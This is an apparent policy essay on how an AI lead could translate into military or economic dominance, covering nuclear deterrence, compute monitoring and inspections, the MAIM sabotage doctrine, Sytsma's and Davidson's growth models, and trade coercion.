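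But the leader may not need a favourable cost ratio. If its economy is ten times the size of the follower's, it can spend ten dollars to cancel each dollar the follower spends. Pimpale concedes that retaliation is usually easier to preserve than to defeat, but expects a leader with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the follower can devise a new one. The danger is greatest for a follower that is several years behind, has a small arsenal and cannot get good AI from anyone else.

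Pimpale doubts that a treaty would help such a follower, because the leader has no reason to sign away an advantage that only it has. Any strike on the leader's AI projects would have to come before the lead became overwhelming.

### What an attacker cannot rehearse

A leader that believed it could disarm a rival would be relying on an untried plan. It can test a missile's accuracy on a range, and it can track a submarine for weeks and check its position later. But it can't rehearse destroying every submarine, launcher and silo within the same few minutes. It also can't test its malware on the rival's nuclear command network, because that might look like the start of a war. It has to test on a model of the network instead, and the model's accuracy depends on how much the leader knows about a system that the rival keeps secret.

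Even AISI's dozen successful runs against a simulated network left the true success rate uncertain. An attacker would need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an attack works at least 99 percent of the time, but it gets no trials of a disarming strike. Simulations can't replace those trials, because the follower may have countermeasures it has never used where the leader could observe them.

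Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government taking that gamble. Governments do take terrible gambles, though, and an AI leader whose system had made correct predictions for years might trust it more than today's presidents would. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make the decision to launch one easier.

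The leader might not have to launch anything. If it built its forces openly and the follower became convinced that its own weapons would not survive an attack, the follower might give in. Brodie wrote that for deterrence, "the prediction is more important than the fact". By the same reasoning, a follower that wrongly believed it could no longer retaliate would be in nearly as weak a position as one that couldn't.

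### Whether the follower notices in time

Winter-Levy argues that a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries adapt. Adapting can be slow. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet navy was late to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them, and the United States became better at tracking them than most people realised. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

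Netting and dummy launchers might take months to deploy, but navies plan submarines decades ahead. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The ten years to 2040 would bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what that submarine's designers had expected by the time it retired.

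Pruet and colleagues say there are still very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and that nobody can reliably project its effect. New sensors also need trials at sea, which AI can't speed up as easily as calculation. After a discovery, armed forces still have to test equipment, train people and change their plans, which Winter-Levy expects to take much longer than the breakthrough.

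A follower could hardly miss 100,000 interceptors in orbit or sensors spread across the oceans, and it would have years to respond while the leader built them. But it might not notice if the leader used AI to get more out of data it already collected, so it could go on trusting submarines that the leader had learned to find. Pruet and colleagues raise a similar possibility for research, that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside.

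One of the worst situations Brodie could imagine in 1946 was a similar one, in which a country secretly had the only atomic bombs while others believed that nobody had any. A follower can't respond to an advance it doesn't know about, so it has to take precautions before it has evidence that it needs them. Cheap precautions make sense even if the leader's AI never becomes good enough to threaten the follower's weapons. Expensive ones are harder to justify, and if both sides take them on suspicion alone, they end up in an arms race.

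### What nuclear weapons leave unprotected

A secure arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly risk nuclear war for, such as its territory and the survival of its government. Within those limits it can be very effective. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has allowed the United States to dictate to those governments on the issues they care about most.

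Below that level, nuclear weapons prevent much less. Ukraine, which has none, smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and attacked airfields there, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The same year, India bombed Pakistani air bases although both countries have nuclear arsenals. An AI leader could impose sanctions, disrupt a rival's companies or drive it out of foreign markets, and a threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. Each step could be too small to justify nuclear war even if together they took away most of the rival's freedom to act.

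Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Many others rely on an ally's, but American promises to protect Germany or Japan are no help if the United States is the leader they fear. In Europe that leaves Britain and France, and Pimpale thinks it very unclear whether they would fight a nuclear power on an ally's behalf. France's threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable when it is defending itself than an ally, because carrying out the threat might lead to the destruction of Paris. A country could try to build its own bomb, but that would probably take years, and the leader might attack before the bomb was finished.

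Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armed forces that use it well and those that don't, so countries without nuclear weapons would be in more danger on the battlefield. But he doesn't expect conquest to be easy, because each new weapon leads to new defences, as drones have in Ukraine, and an AI leader would have to keep replacing the machines it lost. Ruling a conquered country is a separate problem. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to establish the governments it wanted. But it relied on soldiers and local allies, and nobody has yet tried to hold a country with robots and AI surveillance.

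## Monitoring the leader and sabotaging its AI projects

A follower that waits until it faces the leader's robots and missiles is starting its defence very late. It could act earlier, while the leader is still developing the AI that would design them, but only if it knows what the leader is doing.

The simplest benefit of monitoring is warning. A navy that learns two years early that the leader will be able to track its submarines has two more years to hide them. Monitoring also provides the evidence needed for an agreement to limit AI, since few governments would hold back their own AI without some way to check that a rival was doing the same. A weaker state that wants to stop the leader's project by force also needs to know where it is.

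### What a follower can see from outside

Large AI projects need chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide in bulk. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre can be before outsiders lose track of it. They measure size in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022:

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Known data centres at least this large |
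|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for an ordinary building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW, but may miss smaller ones. Chips can also be traced through records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips, or about 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That is still enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three companies make the specialised memory they need.

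A government might succeed in hiding a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say they think the seabed is an unlikely hiding place, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

These figures are more reassuring for a follower watching the leader than for inspectors trying to catch every small violator. A leader trying to pull ahead would want all the compute it could get, and the largest clusters are the easiest to see. But its projects could become harder to detect as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous project halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two and a half years and 1,000 in five.

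Weapons are harder to hide than the research behind them. A leader that used AI to design better missiles would still need factories, test ranges and launch sites. AI makes these easier to watch, because it can compare satellite images of every industrial site in a country week by week. A follower doesn't need the best model for this, because weaker models can also reach the performance ceiling on tasks like recognising a cooling tower, as they can with reading handwritten digits.

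### What stays out of sight

A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, lists three sources of progress that outsiders can easily miss: new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

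AI will probably make this kind of progress even harder to follow. A laboratory that automates its research needs fewer scientists, so fewer people can leak its plans or sell them to a spy. Improvements in how the leader analyses data it already collects, for example to track submarines, are just as hard to detect.

Poor information can lead a follower to attack by mistake as well as to miss a threat. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and taking this for a dash to superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even if monitoring is fairly good. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that the leader is making a bid for domination, and that the follower's analysts detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

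0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Almost three in four alarms would be false. If better access cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 79 percent.

Spies might provide that access, but Arnold warns that spying can itself provoke a crisis. The same access would let a follower steal the leader's methods, so the leader can't tell whether the spies are monitoring its projects or helping the follower catch up.

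### Inspections by agreement

Under an agreement, the leader could let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten say the inspectors would have to make sure that declared data centres do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to those data centres, and that nobody has hidden chips made earlier. They expect that governments could manage the first two tasks with existing means, if necessary by shutting data centres down or halting chip production. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other.

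Researchers are working on tools that both sides could trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic in and out of a cluster, so that inspectors can later check what the chips were doing. The device can't reveal an undeclared cluster. Ordinary inspections are possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The strictest form of auditing, which would look for active deception, is not yet feasible.

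Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument and expect the problem to rule out arms control for AI in general, since so much AI has both civilian and military uses. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would require the very largest data centres, and a government could keep its military AI elsewhere. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training across many small sites.

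### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A follower that can't get an agreement could still threaten to wreck the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) predict that great powers will do this, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, and no state makes the bid because each one knows this.

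The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliation. The saboteurs would begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, if nothing else worked, wider hostilities. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement.

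Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives three reasons for this: data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss their red lines, accept inspections, put data centres far from cities and refrain from hardening them. They compare the last step to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

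If MAIM works, a follower only needs to be able to disrupt the leader's project, not to have AI as good as the leader's or a defence that stops every attack. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to disrupt it, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. But few countries could strike American or Chinese data centres and survive the response. Other countries would depend on a great power doing so for its own reasons.

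### Delaney's three premises

In December 2025, Delaney took the United States as the leader and China as the follower, broke the prediction into three premises, and gave each premise a probability.

The first is that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 70 percent. Once AI automates AI research, a small lead in AI could quickly become a military lead, and an American superintelligence that escaped control would be just as bad for China. China also watches American AI closely and would probably have months or years of warning. But nuclear weapons might still protect China, or its leaders might believe they would. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might recognise the danger too late.

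The next premise is that if China does expect this, it will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 60 percent. A government will take great risks to preserve its sovereignty, and China would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint. But China might fear a war, or believe it could catch up by copying or stealing American models. It might also never find the right moment, because if American AI improves a little every month, no single month's improvement justifies an attack. Delaney answers that vague limits can deter too. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded.

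Delaney also assigns a probability of about 60 percent to the last premise, that the United States would then back down. Americans care more about avoiding a world war than about dominating the world, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But the United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" before. It might also move its AI work to underground or scattered data centres and continue it there.

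The combined probability is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The result is sensitive to the inputs. It would be 39 percent if all three estimates were ten points higher, and 15 percent if they were ten points lower. Delaney's figures also imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more. That consists of a 25 percent chance that the United States then backs down and the two sides reach a settlement, and a 17 percent chance that it doesn't, which leaves two nuclear powers in an open confrontation.

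### Would the threat deter anyone?

Delaney had already criticised MAIM with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, which points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden. A country under nuclear attack also knows who to retaliate against and can be confident that its missiles will do enormous damage, whereas nobody knows how well sabotage of an AI project would work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage happens before the leader has its advantage, so no weapons need to survive a first strike, and that the risk of losing the project can deter a leader even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right about attribution, but their argument doesn't show that sabotage is any more likely to succeed.

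Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a leader who gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, which is also what it would lose if the threat were carried out. It might as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader and finishing the project takes resources worth 5. Continuing is then worthwhile as long as the project's chance of success, after sabotage, is above 5 percent. Saboteurs would have to push the chance below that to make the leader stop, and lower still if the prize were larger.

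Weaker states probably couldn't sabotage the leader's AI projects very effectively. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, observes that even the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage ruins a training run, developers can restart from an earlier copy of the model. In AI war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept advancing, only more slowly.

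That outcome would help followers less than it seems to. If sabotage halves the speed of AI progress on both sides, the earlier follower with a six-month lag and a four-month deployment time will have deployed defences that are eight months of normal progress behind the leader instead of ten. But the follower will now need 12 months to reach the leader's present level and another four to deploy its defences, so its window of vulnerability grows from 10 months to 16. The leader therefore has a slightly smaller advantage but more time to use it. Sabotage that slows only the leader is much better for the follower, but it gives the leader a reason to sabotage the follower in return.

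Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is worth having even against a leader who won't be deterred. The leader would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and by ignoring repeated warnings it would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody will try to dominate.

The timing of the red line is also in dispute. MIRI thinks that waiting until AI does its own research (a "recursion") leaves almost no margin for error. It would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which followers can see from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier limits if responding to a recursion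 proves too slow. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they can't tell when the threat is justified.

### Why racing may defeat itself

Sabotage is one of three reasons Katzke and Futerman think a race for superintelligence is self-defeating. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that the first state to get superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, a rival facing defeat has good reason to attack before the leader finishes.

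A leader that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which also leaves its developers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

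If rivals can steal the leader's research, they keep pace and its lead disappears, but tighter secrecy that stops the theft gives them more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever

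10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

An 11 percent chance that the other side shows restraint would be enough to support an agreement, so monitoring could be far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on valuing a solo win in the race at only 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself. At more than 10, it would race whatever the rival did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a model of that second kind, in which cooperation gives both countries the fastest growth but they end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as AI that escapes control. The argument that racing defeats itself is therefore convincing to a government that fears its own superintelligence, but much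 less so to one that is sure it can control it.

The race could be a mistake even if no decisive advantage exists. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could gain one soon enough to justify the investment. If it can't, the two countries might race for years and end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, each with more dangerous weapons than before.

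### Defences that also protect the leader

Spying and cyber sabotage both rely on weaknesses in the leader's systems. If AI lets defenders find and fix nearly every software flaw, a follower's hospitals and power stations become much safer, but so do the leader's data centres. The follower can then no longer see what the leader is building or quietly slow it down.

Delaney accepts that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that once projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left, which is "a dangerously unstable situation". A follower that might have delayed the leader by six months without killing anyone would have to choose between risking nuclear war and doing nothing.

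American policy proposals mostly favour hardening. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to protect the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure. The think tank IFP recommends stronger protection for model weights, but also wants to keep open the option of international cooperation on automated AI research. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. If both sides are resilient, neither gains much from a surprise attack, but a follower that is falling behind also loses a way to hold the leader back.

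Followers can't keep the leader vulnerable by neglecting their own defences. They have a real choice only when they find a flaw in software that both sides use. They can report the flaw, which protects everyone, or keep it secret to use against the leader. Keeping it secret is usually a poor choice, because the leader's AI has probably found the same flaw already and the leader may have fixed it on its own machines. The cyber part of MAIM thus fits the relative view, since a follower can break into the leader's systems only if its AI stays nearly as capable as the leader's. Missile strikes don't require comparable AI, but they risk nuclear escalation.

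The leader will also finish hardening first, since it has the best AI. It could then watch its rivals' projects for months or years while they were unable to watch its own.

Strong security would not prevent inspections and might make them easier to accept, because a leader confident that a recording device would not leak its secrets gives up less by installing one. But inspectors can enter only if the leader agrees. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival that secures its project against attack and rejects transparency as having confirmed its intentions. Strong security alone is weak evidence of those intentions, because every AI company has ordinary reasons to keep thieves out. Refusing inspectors is stronger evidence, but once the project is secured, a follower might be unable to act on that evidence without using missiles.

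## Domination without a disabling attack: growth, dependence and coercion

A leader whose AI projects are safe from saboteurs might never need to attack anyone. If its economy grew large enough, it could buy most of what it wanted and withhold what others needed. A follower might then lose the power to refuse the leader's demands, even if it could defeat or deter every attack.

### How a lead can feed on itself

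In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a head start in AI turns into lasting economic dominance. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening by itself, so fast that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance.

Sytsma's model has two economies in which AI can do any work that people can. It follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in how much computing hardware they have. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means that the two economies are level. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware isn't scarce, the first two gaps change like this:

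rate of change of x = ax + bz

rate of change of z = cx + dz

The number a is negative if followers copy the leader's AI faster than it improves itself, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying. The number b measures how much developers learn from the use of their AI, and c measures the extent to which better AI encourages wider use. In the simulations, d is always negative because the use of AI spreads to followers.

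When a and d are both negative, the gaps close only if ad is greater than bc. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so ad is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If b and c are both 0.9, bc is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though the follower keeps copying. If a is positive, the leader always pulls away.

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But a richer leader can buy more chips. It then uses more AI, learns more from using it and earns more to spend on chips, while the follower can't afford to keep up.

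Sytsma ran the model for 20 simulated years with 4,000 random combinations of parameters. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* rounds this range to 40 to 60 percent. In about 20 percent of runs the gap closed. In the rest it widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

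A 100-fold gap would be far larger than the one the Industrial Revolution opened between Britain and Mali. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. If a leader had 100 times the follower's output and spent a tenth of it on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

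The range of 40 to 60 percent depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the values of a, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma spread them evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so a was positive, meaning AI progress fed on itself from the start, in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of these, 1,942 (78 percent) reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. By these figures, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a is positive should expect the 100-fold gap about 20 percent of the time.

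Other assumptions matter too. Sytsma lets b and c range from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that neither has an empirical precedent. The parameters stay constant however far apart the economies drift. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as the gap grew, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of widening for ever. The model leaves out alliances, most trade and AI that escapes control. It deals only with income, and Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance".

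Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy restricted the leader's computing power and its investment in additional computing power. It prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases where AI progress did not speed up further AI progress, but in only 12 percent of those where it did. Starting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. But few followers could impose such restrictions, since the leader or its allies usually control the supply of computing power.

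### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If every economy grows by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, though Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. Davidson illustrates the idea with the formula

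Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is the time in years and k sets the speed. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger has 3 times the output of the smaller after 25 years, 6 times after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. After 50 years its output would be infinite, so the formula can hold only until growth runs into physical limits.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce that much, and Davidson thinks a rise like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution could take the United States' own share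 to about 70 percent.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doubts that it would stop a determined leader. If output doubled every year, a country that lost two-thirds of its output could recover in less than two years.

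Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader makes the most money from its AI by selling it to people who own factories, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. American AI might therefore teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. To prevent this, Washington would have to block a huge number of profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that denies advanced AI to authoritarian countries, as it already does with some chips.

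Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than technology does today, and German engineers need a year to take a product apart and copy it, they will be a century of progress behind, at today's pace, when they finish. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would still be far too slow, and that the leader would keep its best technology for itself and sell only the second best.

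Davidson conceded that this was plausible, but expects software improvements to slow eventually, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. Followers could then still catch up if the leader needed many more years to build its robots and factories. But if robots and factories can double in number every month or two, the leader may already own more than half of the world's useful equipment by the time followers have comparable AI. Davidson thinks that is possible but less likely than Kokotajlo does.

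A single company would have to grow even faster. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before its rivals' AI catches up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion of equipment, the company would have to double its stock every month. If it doubled its stock once a year, it would need more than eight years.

### What growth does to the cost of defence

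To be safe, a follower has to be able to pay for its defences, but it doesn't have to match the leader's growth. Suppose adequate defence costs a fixed 5 units. A follower with an output of 100 spends 5 percent of it on defence, and 2.5 percent once its economy has doubled, however much the leader grows.

Now suppose that adequate defence costs a tenth of the leader's output. The follower's bill starts at 20, or a fifth of what it produces. If the leader grows to 10,000 while the follower doubles to 200, the bill rises to 1,000, which is five times the follower's entire output. In general,

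share of the follower's output = r × (leader's output / follower's output)

where r is the cost of defence as a fraction of the leader's output. Ukraine has spent about a third of its output on defence in some years of the war with Russia. A follower willing to spend that much could pay for this second kind of defence only until the leader's economy was a little over three times the size of its own.

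Some of a follower's defences, such as air filters and a proof that a small program is correct, cost about the same however rich the leader becomes. An army that has to fight the leader's robots probably costs more as the leader builds more of them. A follower could therefore grow richer every year and become safer from epidemics and some cyberattacks, but less able to resist an invasion.

Sharing costs also helps more with the first kind. If ten followers share a proof that costs 5 units, each pays half a unit. But if they need a joint army that costs 1,000 units and their combined output is 2,000, they have to spend half of what they produce.

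The leader can also make a fixed defence cost harder to bear by shrinking the follower's economy. If the leader withdrew services the follower relied on, and the follower's output fell from 100 units to 40, a defence that cost 5 units would take 12.5 percent of output instead of 5 percent.

### Dependence on the leader

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. Both countries gain from trade, but the one that would lose much less if it stopped can threaten to stop it. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that this power rises steeply as a country approaches complete control of something others need. SUERF's *Geoeconomic pressure* reports that a country can lose as much power when its control falls from 95 to 85 percent as when it falls from 85 to 50 percent.

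Suppose that a country's output is proportional to its supply of AI services raised to the power 0.1, and that it can't replace what the leader withdraws. Losing half the supply would cut its output by 7 percent, losing 85 percent would cut it by 17 percent, and losing 95 percent would cut it by 26 percent. The last few percent left are worth the most, because a country uses them for whatever it can least do without.

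A follower can therefore protect itself from much of this pressure with a fairly small alternative supplier. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a second supplier with 10 percent of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion a dominant power could attempt. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions hurt it less than many people expected.

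This comes close to a threshold, but the alternative has to remain available and good enough to use. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival powers, each of which may press other countries to stop buying from the other. A follower that gave in would lose the supplier that protected it. An AI model six months behind may be good enough for a tax office but not for companies whose foreign competitors use the best one.

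For AI, the alternative usually has to come from the United States or China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. The White House openly wants other countries to buy American AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes US policy as "establishing global dominance through technology exports".

Using that dominance can weaken it by prompting others to seek alternatives. After the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's best models, the French president warned that European governments could not build on AI that might be switched off overnight. European and Asian customers began to look elsewhere, including to Chinese open-weight models, according to CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm*. Europe, Russia and China likewise spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them the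 use of GPS in a crisis.

Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant power may do better if it commits to using coercion sparingly, because customers who trust it won't build alternatives. This incentive gives followers some protection today, when the leader gains a great deal from their trade. It would protect them much less from a leader about to outgrow everyone, since that leader would soon have little need for their trade.

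The leader depends on others too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the United States relies heavily on Asian companies to make and package its chips. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any machines it built with the leader's AI, because it could wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo expects the leader to bypass ASML by buying it, hiring its staff or going to its suppliers, but Davidson answers that this would take many months. A handful of followers therefore have bargaining power for a while, but countries that mainly export coffee or rely on tourism do not.

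Reliance on the leader's AI also exposes a follower's secrets. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that a state at the centre of a network can watch what passes through the network as well as cut others off from it. A finance ministry that asked the leader's AI how to respond to a trade dispute might reveal the lowest offer it would accept. The ministry could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model were somewhat worse.

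### Resources that nobody owns

A follower's defences protect what it already has, but most of the energy and materials in the solar system belong to nobody. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that a leader could use a temporary advantage to claim most of the rest without attacking anyone.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader produces 90 percent of the world's output only because its technology is better. Once technology reaches its limits, the others catch up and the leader's share falls. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps that share even when everyone has the same technology.

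Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space. Other countries would see the danger and could launch their own spacecraft if they had good enough ones. Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would sell them any. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon and planets, but no court could make a dominant leader obey it. Governments also disagree about whether the treaty lets companies keep what they mine there.

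Nuclear weapons let a much poorer country resist a leader's demands, but they may not do so for long. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a leader with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have much less to fear from a strike on Earth. A nuclear-armed follower would therefore have to object while the leader's factories were still within reach, but it might struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over an asteroid mine.

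### When superior force doesn't bring control

The United States has had enormous advantages over countries it then failed to control. In Vietnam it had more than half a million troops at the peak of the war, and it dropped more bombs on Indochina than the Allies dropped in all of the Second World War. North Vietnam still took Saigon in 1975. In Afghanistan, American-led forces drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001 and fought them for most of the next 20 years. The Taliban retook Kabul as the Americans left. At market exchange rates, American income per person in 2002 was about 200 times Afghanistan's, twice the gap Sytsma counts as decisive.

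Weisiger argues that AI might make this kind of failure more likely. If people suspect that the leader's AI wrote the messages urging them to cooperate, they may resist harder.

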